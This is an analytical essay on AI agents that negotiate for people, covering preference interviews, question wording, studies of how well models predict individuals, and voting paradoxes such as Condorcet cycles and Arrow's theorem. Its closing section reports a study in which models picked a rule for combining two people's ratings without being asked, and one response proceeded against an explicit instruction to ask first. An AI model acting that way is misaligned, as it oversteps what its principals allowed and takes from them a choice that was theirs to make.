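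Models that can write good questions may still misjudge when to ask them. CLIPR, the system in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026), chooses which subject to ask about next and decides when it has enough information. It then writes the person's preferences as a numbered list of rules. The person can easily check this list, but the method depends on the model's judgment about when to stop asking.

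A more capable representative will not necessarily consult its principal more. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) gave several models ambiguous requests and varied how much the models reasoned before responding. The models generally asked fewer questions when they reasoned more. They seemed to use the extra reasoning to improve their answer to one reading of the request, without considering whether it was the right reading.

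Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' own system, REVOIR, has the model estimate the value of a question before asking it. The model writes several guesses about what the user wants, in ordinary language, and scores how well each fits the conversation so far. It then drafts a few questions, predicts the answers, and estimates how much each question could improve its result. On household tasks with hidden preferences such as "use non-dairy milk", REVOIR did about as well as an assistant that always asked, with one-eleventh as many questions. When it also had examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the hidden preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

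REVOIR also asks fewer questions when users can easily correct it afterwards. If a short reply is enough to fix a wrong answer, guessing is often quicker than asking. A representative can work this way when it drafts a proposal that only its principal sees. An offer is much harder to correct once it has been made to the other side, so the representative should ask more questions before sending an offer than before showing one to its principal.

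Other researchers have trained the skill into the model. Li, Chang and Garcia trained a small language model to imitate their film program's conversations with thousands of simulated users. Each user had hidden weights on eight features of a film. The model could ask for ten comparisons before recommending a film the user had not seen. On a scale from 0 for the user's favourite to 1 for their least favourite, its recommendations improved from 0.50, the level of chance, to 0.10. The best result previously reported for a language model was 0.16.

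The small model did well only when it learned to write down its current estimate of the weights before each question. Versions that learned only which questions to ask gathered plenty of information but used it poorly in their recommendations. A principal could also read the written estimate and object to it. But the model's skill did not carry over to a type of task missing from its training. The simulated users had fixed weights and never contradicted themselves, and REVOIR's users were simulated as well, so it is still unclear how well either approach would work with a freelancer who is tired, evasive or undecided.

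### Values, wishes, limits and guesses

An agent can misinterpret a truthful answer, for example by treating a wish as a requirement. CLIPR's interview about food and drink produced replies such as "Cold, always", "Healthier when possible" and "Avoid caffeine after 2 pm". The first sounds like a fixed requirement and the second like a wish. The third may depend on a belief about sleep, and might change if the person learned that the drink was decaffeinated.

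The freelancer's interview could contain a similar mixture.

| Remark | What it probably is | A question to check |
|---|---|---|
| "I want work I can be proud of." | A value | Which terms would make the difference? |
| "I'd like $5,000." | A wish | Would you refuse $4,600 with the late deadline? |
| "I can't deliver before June." | A limit | What would happen if you had to? |
| "They'll never pay more than $4,500." | A guess about the client | What makes you think so? |

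Only the wish fits neatly into the weighted sum. A value has to be translated into contract terms first, and several contracts may satisfy it. The agent should keep a limit out of the sum and reject any deal that breaks it. If the agent records "not before June" as a very high weight on the deadline, a large enough fee will outweigh the limit, and the agent will promise work the freelancer cannot deliver. *Is That Clear?* (2026) describes a user study designed around this kind of failure, in which some of the AI's recommendations followed the preference a person had just expressed but broke a hard constraint.

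The opposite mistake is to treat a wish as a limit, which can rule out good deals. Some of the agents that Pan and colleagues tested made this mistake when they spoke to the other side.

People often ask for what they think they can get, so their stated wishes include guesses about the other side. A freelancer might ask for $4,500 because they think the client won't pay more. If the agent records $4,500 as the fee the freelancer wants, it may settle for that much when the client would have paid $5,000. The guess belongs in the agent's model of the client, separate from the freelancer's preferences, where the agent can correct it based on the client's offers. It therefore helps to ask first what the freelancer would want if the client agreed to everything, and then what they expect the client to say.

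### How the wording steers the answer

One of CLIPR's questions was whether the user preferred "healthier options", such as fresh fruit, or was "more inclined toward indulgent treats". The user chose the healthier options. Someone who prefers treats might have given the same answer, because it sounds sensible and the alternative sounds slightly shameful. A fairer question would have been "Do you usually have fruit or biscuits in the afternoon?"

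Wording can matter even when neither answer is embarrassing. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that threatened 600 lives. When the safer response was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it, but only 22% chose it when the same outcome was described as 400 people dying.

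An agent can easily influence the freelancer's answers in a similar way. It could ask how much extra money would make up for the early deadline, or how much the freelancer would give up to get the late one. With weights of 30 and 70 and no limit on the fee, both answers should be about $2,300. But in the first question, the freelancer already has the late deadline, and people usually want more for giving something up than they would pay to get it. If the agent adds "would $500 be enough?", the answer will probably move towards $500.

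Open questions influence the answers less, but the answers are vaguer. A reasonable order is to start with open questions, then move to comparisons, and mention specific figures last. The agent can also ask about the most important trade-offs in two opposite ways. If the answers disagree, it should show the freelancer both rather than average them and treat the result as a measurement. If the freelancer still can't choose, the agent should keep a wide range of possible weights and ask again when a real offer depends on them.

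It also helps to record each question next to its answer, so that anyone checking the agent's work can see what the agent suggested. If the notes say only that the freelancer would accept $500, a reader could think the freelancer came up with that figure, even though the agent suggested it.

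## How accurately agents have predicted the people they represent

Researchers can test how well an agent understands a person by having it predict choices the person has not made yet, then comparing the predictions with what the person chooses. The percentage of correct predictions means little by itself. Most people want more money and less risk, so an agent that knows nothing about the person will often be right. A score of 100% is also unrealistic, because people sometimes give different answers when asked the same question twice.

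### Thirteen choices against a written prompt

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, the economists Keaton Ellis and Wanying Huang tested whether people convey their preferences to an agent better by describing them or by making choices. Each of 267 American adults chose between the lotteries in 13 pairs. In a few pairs one lottery was plainly better, while in others the average payouts were close. The participants then each wrote a prompt telling an agent how to choose for them, and could look back at their choices while writing. Finally, they chose from 13 similar new pairs. Ellis and Huang did not tell them that these choices would be the test, so they had no reason to imitate their prompts.

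Claude Opus 4.5 then predicted the new choices, working from different information each time.

| Source of the prediction | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% |
| Claude, knowing nothing about the person | 65% |
| Claude, with the person's own prompt | 71% |
| Claude, with a prompt that an AI wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| Claude, with the person's 13 choices | 74% |
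| A standard economic model fitted to the same choices | 75% |

Claude correctly predicted about 8.5 of a person's 13 answers when it knew nothing about them, 9.2 when it had their prompt and 9.6 when it had their choices. Seeing 13 choices therefore gained Claude about one more correct answer than knowing nothing. An economic model that describes each person by their attitude to risk, and allows for occasional mistakes, had a score statistically indistinguishable from Claude's. This suggests that Claude was using the choices about as well as a standard method can.

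Two choices from the harder questions were enough to match the prompt. Two from the easy questions raised the score only from 65% to 68%. Nearly everyone answers an easy question the same way, so the answer reveals little about the person.

The prompts were worse mainly because people found them hard to write. They averaged 239 characters, against 1,546 for the ones Claude wrote from the same choices. People also used "highest" and "chance" far more often than Claude, which preferred "expected" and "value". Claude's prompts did about as well as the choices themselves, so a text can hold the information. A representative could therefore ask its principal to make a few choices, draft the mandate from them, and let the principal correct the draft. Ellis and Huang did not test the correction step.

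The choice-based agent was more accurate than the prompt-based agent for 46% of participants, less accurate for 28%, and equally accurate for the rest. Participants each had to pick one of the two agents to act for them. Among those for whom one agent was more accurate, 56% picked it, which is not significantly better than chance (p = 0.133). Most chose the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong. This is a problem for Mansbridge's suggestion that principals should put their effort into selecting an agent that shares their aims.

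### People who are hard to describe

The prompts lagged furthest behind for people who made a kind of choice named after the French economist Maurice Allais. Consider two decisions, with prizes chosen here for illustration:

- $30 for certain, or an 80% chance of $40.
- A 25% chance of $30, or a 20% chance of $40.

The lower pair is the upper pair with every probability divided by four. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, a person multiplies the value they place on each prize by its probability and picks the option with the larger result. Dividing every probability by four can't change which option that is. Yet many people choose the certain $30 in the upper pair and the chance of $40 in the lower pair, a pattern economists call the common ratio effect.

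A related switch is the common consequence effect. Suppose people choose between $30 for certain and a lottery with a 75% chance of $30, a 20% chance of $40 and a 5% chance of nothing. Both options include a 75% chance of $30. Replacing that shared part with a 75% chance of nothing gives the lower pair again, a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $40. The theory implies that this change shouldn't affect their choice, but it often does.

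Ellis and Huang counted how many times, up to four, each participant showed one of these effects or its reverse in the first set of choices. For the quarter of participants who showed none, the prompt and the choices worked about equally well. With each additional effect, accuracy was 4.1 points lower for the agent with the prompt, but only 2.6 points lower for the agent with the choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who showed more effects may have preferences with more dimensions, which their choices reflect even though they can't easily list them.

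Such switches could easily come up in a negotiation. A freelancer might take a firm offer of $3,000 over an 80% chance of getting $4,000. But if the client's project has only a one-in-four chance of going ahead, the same freelancer might hold out for the $4,000, since neither payment is certain. An agent whose notes describe the freelancer as cautious would predict the second choice incorrectly.

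Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4 and got much the same results, with two exceptions. First, GPT-5.4 was worse than Claude at writing prompts. It predicted 71% of choices with its own prompts, no better than with the ones people wrote, but 74% with Claude's. Second, on the roughly one-quarter of questions where a person's prompt and choices pointed to different answers, Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time when given both, while GPT-5.4 followed it 49% of the time. Ellis and Huang think this difference reflects how the companies train their models. Two representatives with identical notes on a principal could therefore sign different deals because they give different weight to what the principal said and did. It seems sensible for a representative to ask the principal when the two conflict.

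### A market for books

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) tested agents that had talked to the people they represented. It was a more controlled follow-up to the company's earlier *Project Deal*, in which agents traded people's belongings after an intake interview. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. A Claude agent then represented each employee, negotiating with the other agents for a book that person would enjoy.

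Participants also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared their rankings with their agents'. Ten books form 45 pairs, and agents agreed with their participants on which book was better in 61% of them. An agent that ordered the books at random would agree on 50%. So the conversation, together with whatever Claude already knew about books and readers, helped the agent match its participant on about five more pairs than random ordering would.

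Anthropic considers the agents' 61% accuracy surprisingly good for such a short chat, which seems fair. But some books appeal to more people than others, so an agent that ranked them by popularity would probably beat 50% too. Without that comparison, we can't tell from the 61% how much the agents learned about each person. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, for example, an agent scored 65% without knowing anything about the participant.

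The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they lacked information about the people they represented. Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model affected an agent's negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did, although in the experiment by Imas, Lee and Misra, where the principals wrote the instructions themselves, it mattered a great deal who wrote them. A better model may be a better trader, but if it wrongly predicts that its principal likes thrillers, it will use that skill to get books the principal doesn't want.

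### Digital twins

The largest tests of individual prediction come from research on digital twins. Here, a digital twin is a language model that is given extensive data about one person and answers new questions as that person would. Researchers mostly want to use twins in place of survey participants, but companies could also use them to negotiate.

Two early studies reported high relative accuracy. One built twins of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews and reported 85% on a standard American social survey. The other, Twin-2K-500, used more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions and reported 88%. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains that relative accuracy is the twin's accuracy divided by the accuracy with which people reproduce their own answers two weeks later. The Twin-2K-500 twins had an absolute accuracy of about 72%, which implies that people matched their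 own earlier answers about 82% of the time.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, compared digital twins with models that knew only demographic facts about each person, a comparison the Twin-2K-500 researchers did not make. They invited people from the Twin-2K-500 sample back for 19 new studies, on subjects from privacy to luxury goods, and asked the twins the same questions. In all, they compared 164 kinds of answer from 1,784 people.

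They measured accuracy as 1 minus the distance between the twin's answer and the person's, with the distance expressed as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the distance is 1/6 and the accuracy is 0.833. They also measured correlation, which shows whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did the same.

| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation with the real people |
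|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The original questionnaires took people an average of 145 minutes. Twins built from all those answers were not significantly more accurate than twins that knew only facts such as age, income and political party. The answers improved the correlation, but it remained weak, at 0.197. If responses follow a bell curve, this means that when two people differ, their twins will differ in the same direction about 56% of the time. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

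Later studies mostly agree. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could fill in personality questionnaires as particular people would. Many models gave scores close to those of people in general, so a low average error did not prove that they could predict individuals accurately. GPT-4, a model from 2023, was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reviews a test covering 67,201 people in 74 countries, which found a systematic but modest match with individuals, and another on the European Social Survey, which found a negligible match.

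*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) describes an experiment from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers chose between pairs of policies from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six language models on some of these choices and used them to predict others. The models were generally more accurate than a rule that left-wing voters always prefer Lula's policies and right-wing voters Bolsonaro's, so they had apparently learned something about people's views that party loyalty doesn't capture. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) notes that training models on observed behaviour can improve predictions of what people do later.

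These results may differ because of the kind of information the agents had rather than the amount. The Brazilian models learned from choices between policies and predicted choices of the same kind, and Ellis and Huang's agents used choices about lotteries to predict choices about very similar lotteries. Peng and colleagues' twins had to use personality tests to predict opinions on topics such as hiring algorithms. No study has varied the kind of information directly, but the pattern suggests that a representative would learn more from a few questions about the contract being negotiated than from a long general profile.

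### Knowing a population without knowing its members

A model can describe a population perfectly and still predict individual preferences little better than a coin toss. Suppose 60 out of 100 freelancers would rather have a late deadline than a high fee. A model that predicts "deadline" for 60 of them chosen at random and "fee" for the rest gets the proportions exactly right, but it will be right about an individual only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A model that predicts "deadline" for everybody is right about 60% of individuals, although it describes the population badly.

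The same thing happens with answers on a scale. If a model guesses too high for half the people and too low for the other half, the mistakes cancel out in the average. That is fine for a pollster, who needs only the average, but it doesn't help a freelancer whose agent has guessed wrong. *Answering the persona, not the person* reports that a test using the European Social Survey found no connection between how well a model reproduced the whole sample and how well it reproduced individuals.

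Twins also vary less than people do. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) describes them as falling back towards the population mean on unfamiliar material. In a negotiation, this would hide the differences that make a good trade possible. In the original example, the freelancer gave the fee 30 points and the client gave it 80, so trading the fee for the deadline was worth 70 + 80 = 150 points, compared with 100 for splitting both issues. If a model pulls both estimates halfway towards their average of 55, it will estimate the fee at 42.5 points for the freelancer and 67.5 for the client. The trade then appears to be worth 125 points, a gain of 25 over splitting instead of 50. If the model pulls both estimates all the way to 55, the trade appears to be worth 100, no better than splitting both issues.

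### Which mistakes change the deal

None of these scores measures how much a principal would lose from the agent's errors. An error does not harm the freelancer if the agent still picks the right deal, and the size of the error is a poor guide to whether the agent will. Suppose again that the agent must choose between the trade, whose value equals the freelancer's weight on the deadline, and the split, which is worth 50.

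| True weight on the deadline | Agent's estimate | Error | Agent's choice | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 95 | 25 | Trade | 0 |
| 70 | 55 | 15 | Trade | 0 |
| 70 | 45 | 25 | Split | 20 |
| 52 | 48 | 4 | Split | 2 |

A distance-based measure, like Peng and colleagues', would give the two 25-point errors the same score, although only one of them does any harm. Counting matching choices, as Ellis and Huang did, would not distinguish between the errors in the last two rows, even though one does ten times as much harm as the other.

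The lottery scores may make Claude's predictions look worse than they are. Claude predicted 99% of the easy choices from a person's earlier ones, but only 69% of the hard ones, many of which were hard because the lotteries had similar average payouts. If a person barely prefers one lottery to the other, picking the wrong one does little harm. The same is true of a representative's mistakes on contract terms where the principal barely prefers one option to another, as happens with some terms.

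Errors about the reservation value can do more damage, because they can end the talks. Suppose the freelancer would accept anything above $4,300 and the client would pay up to $4,500. If the agent thinks the freelancer's minimum is $4,400, a deal is still possible. If it thinks the minimum is $4,000, it may agree to $4,100, but the freelancer can refuse to ratify that. If it thinks the minimum is $4,600, it will walk away from a job the freelancer wanted, and ratification can't correct this because there is no deal to approve.

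Errors also add up across a contract. If its mistakes were independent, an agent that is right 74% of the time on each of ten clauses would get all ten right only about 5% of the time. At the 99% rate for easy questions, it would get all ten right about 90% of the time. So a representative could probably handle a standard contract much better than the average scores imply, while one unusual and important clause might deserve most of the principal's attention.

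An agent can avoid some mistakes by passing questions back to the principal when it is unsure. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) tested this with digital twins of online survey workers. Each twin answered only when the model behind it gave its prediction a probability above 75%, and left the other questions to the worker. The twins answered 51.1% of the questions, and their answers were off by an average of 0.97 points on a seven-point scale. That error might be acceptable in a survey, but in a negotiation one point could be the difference between mildly approving of a clause and being indifferent to it. The agent should therefore also ask when it is fairly confident but a small error would change which deal it picks.

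### Why contracts may be easier or harder

Lotteries are in some ways an easy test. Each one is just a list of amounts and probabilities, and Ellis and Huang also displayed the average payout and the spread. But a contract can contain terms the principal has never thought about, and one term can change the value of another. The test questions also closely resembled those the agent had learned from, while a client can propose something new.

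However, few people have practised describing their attitude to risk in the abstract, whereas the freelancer knows why the late deadline matters and could explain it in a sentence. Ellis and Huang's agents also could not ask questions, so a participant who wrote "go for the best chance" never had to say whether that meant the best chance of winning something or of winning the most. An agent might therefore score higher after a good interview.

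Taste in books is hard to predict from the reasons people give, since someone can love one novel about the sea and be bored by another. People ranking books they haven't read are also partly guessing, so their rankings are an uncertain standard for judging the agent. Business terms are probably more predictable, since a person with rent due on the first of the month will want early payment under almost any contract. But a principal in a serious negotiation may hide their real minimum from their agent, which would make its predictions less accurate. Participants choosing books have little reason to hide what they like, because the stakes are low and there is no walkaway price.

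### What the scores mean for the three views

The results give some support to following the principal's wishes, but only if the agent checks important predictions before acting on them. Agents learn about individuals' preferences, and can learn as much from a few well-chosen comparisons as from the principal's own written instructions. But when an agent is wrong on a quarter of the choices, its prediction alone is not enough to establish that the principal wants a particular deal.

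These failures don't give a trustee any advantage. It has to know how much running the company means to this particular founder to judge what would be good for them, and a model that falls back on the typical founder will serve the typical founder's interests instead. But the tests can't show that a trustee would do worse either, because they count an agent as wrong whenever it disagrees with the person, even if the person made a mistake. Peng and colleagues found that twins tend to be more rational than the people they imitate. They consider this a distortion, as a supporter of the delegate model would, but a trustee might regard some of it as better judgment.

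These results give limited support to the argument that the principal should stay in the negotiation. Weak predictions are a reason for the principal to be available for close or high-stakes decisions, but not necessarily to be present throughout. People are also imperfect guides to their own preferences, if they reproduce only about 82% of their own answers two weeks later. The experiments did not test the stronger claim that people find out what they want by hearing the other side, because participants did not hear another party's reasons before making the choices their agents had to predict.

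## Why a group may have no consistent preference to report

An agent that perfectly predicted every member's preferences might still be unable to say what a company wants. Even if each member's preferences are consistent, combining them by majority vote can produce inconsistent group preferences. Better interviews don't fix this, because the agent already knows what each member wants.

### A vote that goes in circles

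Suppose a company is buying software from a supplier who would agree to any of three packages. Package A is fast, package B is cheap, and package C exposes the company to little legal liability. Three departments each have one vote.

| Department | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | A (fast) | B (cheap) | C (low liability) |
| Sales | B (cheap) | C (low liability) | A (fast) |
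| Legal | C (low liability) | A (fast) | B (cheap) |

Suppose a company's engineering, legal and sales teams each have one vote on three packages, A, B and C. Engineering and legal prefer A to B, and engineering and sales prefer B to C. A person who preferred A to B and B to C would normally prefer A to C as well, but sales and legal prefer C to A. Every package loses to another by two votes to one, so the company has no favourite.

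The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) introduces it with the same three rankings. An agent can easily miss it. If the agent asks the company only about A against B and B against C, it will probably assume that the company prefers A to C and report the ranking A, B, C, which is the engineers' ranking. If it had skipped a different comparison, it would have reported the sales ranking or the legal one.

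If three departments ranked three packages at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or about 6%, would produce such a cycle. But contracts usually have several issues with many possible terms. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that when a group votes by majority over several issues, cycles generally include almost every option. A series of majority votes can then lead from nearly any contract to nearly any other.

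### How the other side can use the cycle

If the company votes on two packages and then compares the winner with the third, the third always wins. A supplier who wants to sell B can therefore offer A and C first. The company picks C, then switches to B when the supplier mentions it. A supplier who wants to sell A would hold A back until last.

The supplier could also charge for each switch. Bar-Hillel and Margalit call this a "money pump" in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* (1988), and it works like Lichtenstein and Slovic's trap for their gambler. If the company holds package A, sales and legal vote to pay $1,000 from the company's budget to move to C. Engineers and sales then vote to pay $1,000 to move to B, and engineers and legal vote to pay $1,000 to move back to A. The company ends up with its original contract and $3,000 less. A real company would notice quickly and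 stop, but as Bar-Hillel and Margalit point out, the choice made by a stopping rule may be arbitrary.

Controlling the order of votes can also work in practice. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) grew out of a flying club's vote on which aircraft to own. The researchers were members who had their own views about the fleet and a chance to shape the agenda. They concluded that in some circumstances a person can control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda, but they could not yet say how wide the range of those circumstances was.

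Voters who look ahead might seem safe from this, but they may not be. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, studied someone who makes every proposal and can adapt each one to the last vote. In their example, three voters rank four policies as follows:

- **Voter 1:** Z, W, X, Y
- **Voter 2:** X, Y, Z, W
- **Voter 3:** Y, Z, W, X

The current policy is Z, and the proposer wants W. The proposer offers Y, then X, then W, and each offer passes by two votes to one. Yet all three voters rank W just below Z, the policy they started with. Even if the voters foresee this, they can't prevent it, because if they reject Y in the first round, the proposer can use the two remaining rounds to get X, which two of them like even less than W.

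Ali and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, the proposer always gets their favourite policy if, for every other policy, there is an alternative that both the proposer and a majority prefer. Side payments make this condition hold under any voting rule that gives nobody a veto. Their model concerns legislatures, but a supplier who makes all the offers and honours each draft the company accepts is in much the same position as the proposer.

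The proposer also needs a deadline, because earlier research that Ali and colleagues discuss found that the proposer has much less power when the group can always reopen the question. A supplier may therefore have reason to invent a deadline. Feld, Grofman and Miller are generally less worried, and argue that plausible agendas will probably lead to outcomes near the centre of the range of positions. An AI representative could also protect the group simply by keeping track of the points everyone agrees on. In the four-policy example, it would refuse to finish at W while Z was still available.

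### Three directors and two questions

A group can also contradict itself about its reasons. Suppose three directors agree that the company should sign with a supplier only if the supplier is reliable and the price is fair.

| Director | Is the supplier reliable? | Is the price fair? | Should we sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | No | No |
| Second | No | Yes | No |
| Third | Yes | Yes | Yes |
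| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the board as a whole thinks the supplier is reliable and the price is fair, agrees that this is enough reason to sign, and still refuses to sign. Two agents could understand every director correctly and still disagree about what the board wants, because an agent that asked about reliability and price would report that the board wants the deal, while one that asked only whether to sign would report that it doesn't.

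Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges, where one majority can find that a contract was valid, another that the defendant's conduct breached it, and a third that the defendant is not liable. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, called this the "discursive dilemma" and showed that it extends beyond majority voting. They proved that if a procedure accepts any consistent set of views from the members, treats the members equally, and handles every question in the same way, it cannot always give answers that are complete, consistent, and include whatever follows from them.

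The questions can come up months apart. In an example from List and Pettit, a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, then has to decide in September whether to cut other spending. A representative that consults its principal several times during long talks could likewise collect incompatible instructions, each backed by a majority.

The directors disagree about facts, so a reference from one of the supplier's other customers might settle their disagreement. The departments, however, could agree on every fact about the three packages and still have the same cycle.

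### What Arrow proved

Kenneth Arrow, whose work on hidden information appeared earlier, asked whether some cleverer way of combining people's rankings would avoid cycles. He set five conditions, which in plain words are:

- **Any preferences:** the method works whatever rankings people turn out to have.
- **A proper ranking:** the result runs from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never in a circle.
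- **Unanimity:** if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- **No dictator:** there is nobody whose preferences the group's ranking must follow whatever the others think.
- **Independence:** how the group ranks two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that with more than two options, no method meets all five conditions. Majority voting between pairs fails only the second, because it doesn't always give a proper ranking. A points system always does, but it violates the independence condition, which can matter in a negotiation.

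Suppose each department gives three points to its first choice, two to its second and one to its last. All three packages get six points. The supplier, who wants to sell A, now adds package D, a slightly worse copy of A that every department ranks just below it. Each department now gives four points to its first choice, three to its second, two to its third and one to its last, so A gets nine, C gets eight, B gets seven and D gets six. No department ranks D first or has changed its ranking of the other three, but adding D has turned the tie into a win for A.

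Arrow proved that no method works for every possible set of rankings, but many actual groups have rankings that can be combined consistently. He also considered only rankings, which leave out how strongly anyone feels. And a group without a consistent ranking can still make a decision. Some writers, following the political scientist William Riker, therefore went too far when they took the theorem to show that the will of the people is an incoherent idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, most theorists have moved past the early negative readings and now study the trade-offs in each procedure.

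### Ways out, and what they cost

Majority voting works well when the options lie along a single line, such as price, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that an odd number of such voters never produces a cycle, and that the middle voter's favourite wins. Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that no single line fits the rankings in a Condorcet cycle. If three packages lie on a line, the middle one can't be anyone's last choice, but each of A, B and C is some department's last choice.

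The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that discussion has moved groups closer to this pattern, which is one more reason to keep people in the negotiation. However, an agent that tries to bring this about could choose the contract by choosing which department to talk to, even if it made only honest arguments. If it persuades legal that B is better than A, B beats both other packages. If it persuades engineers that C is better than B, C wins, and if it persuades sales that A is better than C, A wins.

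**Scores.** The departments could rate the packages instead of ranking them. Suppose each gives 100 to its favourite and 0 to its least favourite.

| Department | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 100 | 90 | 0 |
| Sales | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| Legal | 70 | 0 | 100 |
| **Total** | **170** | **190** | **120** |
| **Total if legal counts double** | **240** | **190** | **220** |

B wins, but only because the common scale treats each department as having the same amount at stake. The lawyers might say that a lawsuit would hurt far more than a late release. If their scores count double, A wins. The economist Amartya Sen showed that measuring how strongly each person feels is not enough to escape Arrow's problem unless those feelings can also be compared between people. The trade-off weights in a negotiation raise the same issue. They add up to 100 for every person, so an agent that adds them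 across people treats everyone as having equally much to gain or lose.

A company may be able to use money as the common measure. Bar-Hillel and Margalit observe that a board concerned only with the company's finances stands in for a single person with a single goal. The departments then disagree about which package will earn the most, and evidence can help answer that question. A nation negotiating over farm tariffs and drug prices has no such measure for comparing a farmer's livelihood with a patient's medicine.

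Group members could also grade each package with words such as "good" and "poor". If the group then ranks packages by their middle grade, it can satisfy versions of all Arrow's conditions without measuring how strong anyone's preferences are. But members have to mean roughly the same thing by "good", and a cautious lawyer and an optimistic salesperson may not.

If the departments bargain among themselves, any agreement between two of them gives the third a chance to break it. If engineers and sales agree on B, legal can offer engineers A, which both prefer to B. Sales can then offer legal C, and engineers can offer sales B again. The bargaining ends only if the company has a rule for ending it. If the first agreement is binding, the outcome depends on who talks to whom first. If all three must agree, it depends on which department can most easily go without any software.

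An AI mediator might make the bargaining easier, but it won't necessarily reach the same result as a formula for combining preferences. *Fair Agents* (2026) describes a comparison in which Uchoa and colleagues found that mediation by language models can favour marginalised groups, while formulas tend to maximise overall benefit.

A group can also agree to decide some questions first, in a fixed order, and accept whatever follows from the answers. Kenneth Shepsle answered McKelvey's result in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (1979) by considering votes on one issue at a time. The three directors, for example, could vote on reliability and price, then sign because both votes were "yes". A fixed order keeps the supplier from choosing the order, but it gives the same power to whoever sets it. List and Pettit write, "One individual's conclusion may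 be another's premise," so the group also has to agree on which questions come first.

The method can even produce a decision that nobody supports. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to fund a safety device. They would do it only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can all bear the loss. Each employee thinks a different one of these conditions is not met, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But two of the three think each condition is met, so a group that votes only on the conditions will make the sacrifice.

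The group could instead report only the answers that a large majority of its members share, and leave the other questions open. List and Pettit show that this guarantees consistency if the required majority is large enough. With three linked questions, more than two thirds of the members must give the same answer, or at least seven out of nine. On a board of three, all three must agree, and the directors above are not unanimous on any question.

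The departments would do better because they agree that any of the three packages beats having no software, and that A beats the worse copy of it. The representative can negotiate on that basis, find out which packages it can get and on what terms, and report back. This is often enough. If only A and B are available, the company has a clear majority for A, because a cycle needs at least three options. But the representative should check that the supplier really has withdrawn C, since removing an option can control the result as effectively as choosing the order in which options are compared.

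An incomplete report seems the best starting point for an AI representative, since it adds nothing that the group hasn't decided. But negotiating this way takes longer, because a representative that can accept only what everyone supports may have to return to the group repeatedly, and a supplier with other customers might not wait.

### Who chooses the rule

If a representative interviews the three departments and reports that "the company wants B", it has combined three rankings into one answer. It might have added up scores, asked about the packages in a convenient order, or given more weight to the department that wrote the longest messages. Each of these is a rule for combining preferences, even if nobody wrote it down, and somebody should have the authority to choose the rule.

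Language models usually choose the rule without being asked. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus the ratings of two people who had to pick one of five options together. In one case the ratings were:

| Person | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |

Option C has the highest total, 10, but the first person gets almost nothing from it. Option D totals 8 and gives each person 4. C is the better choice for maximizing total satisfaction, and D is the better choice for protecting the less satisfied person.

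Du tested 1,200 cases in which these two rules gave different answers. When the user didn't specify who should decide how to combine the ratings, the models recommended a single option 93% to 98% of the time. When the user told them not to make that decision and to ask first, they went ahead anyway in only one response in the experiment. In nearly all the others, they explained which rule led to which option and asked the user to choose. When the user told the models to pick a reasonable method themselves, they always gave one answer.

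The answers depended heavily on the model. When allowed to choose, GPT and Qwen picked the option with the highest total about 80% of the time on ratings that Du generated at random, while Claude did so 53% of the time. With real film ratings, the figures were 58% for GPT, 86% for Qwen and 41% for Claude. Repeating an identical request changed the chosen option in 8% to 20% of cases. All three models applied both rules perfectly when told which one to use, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain these differences. A company that leaves this decision to its AI representative may therefore get a different contract if it switches AI suppliers or repeats the same request.

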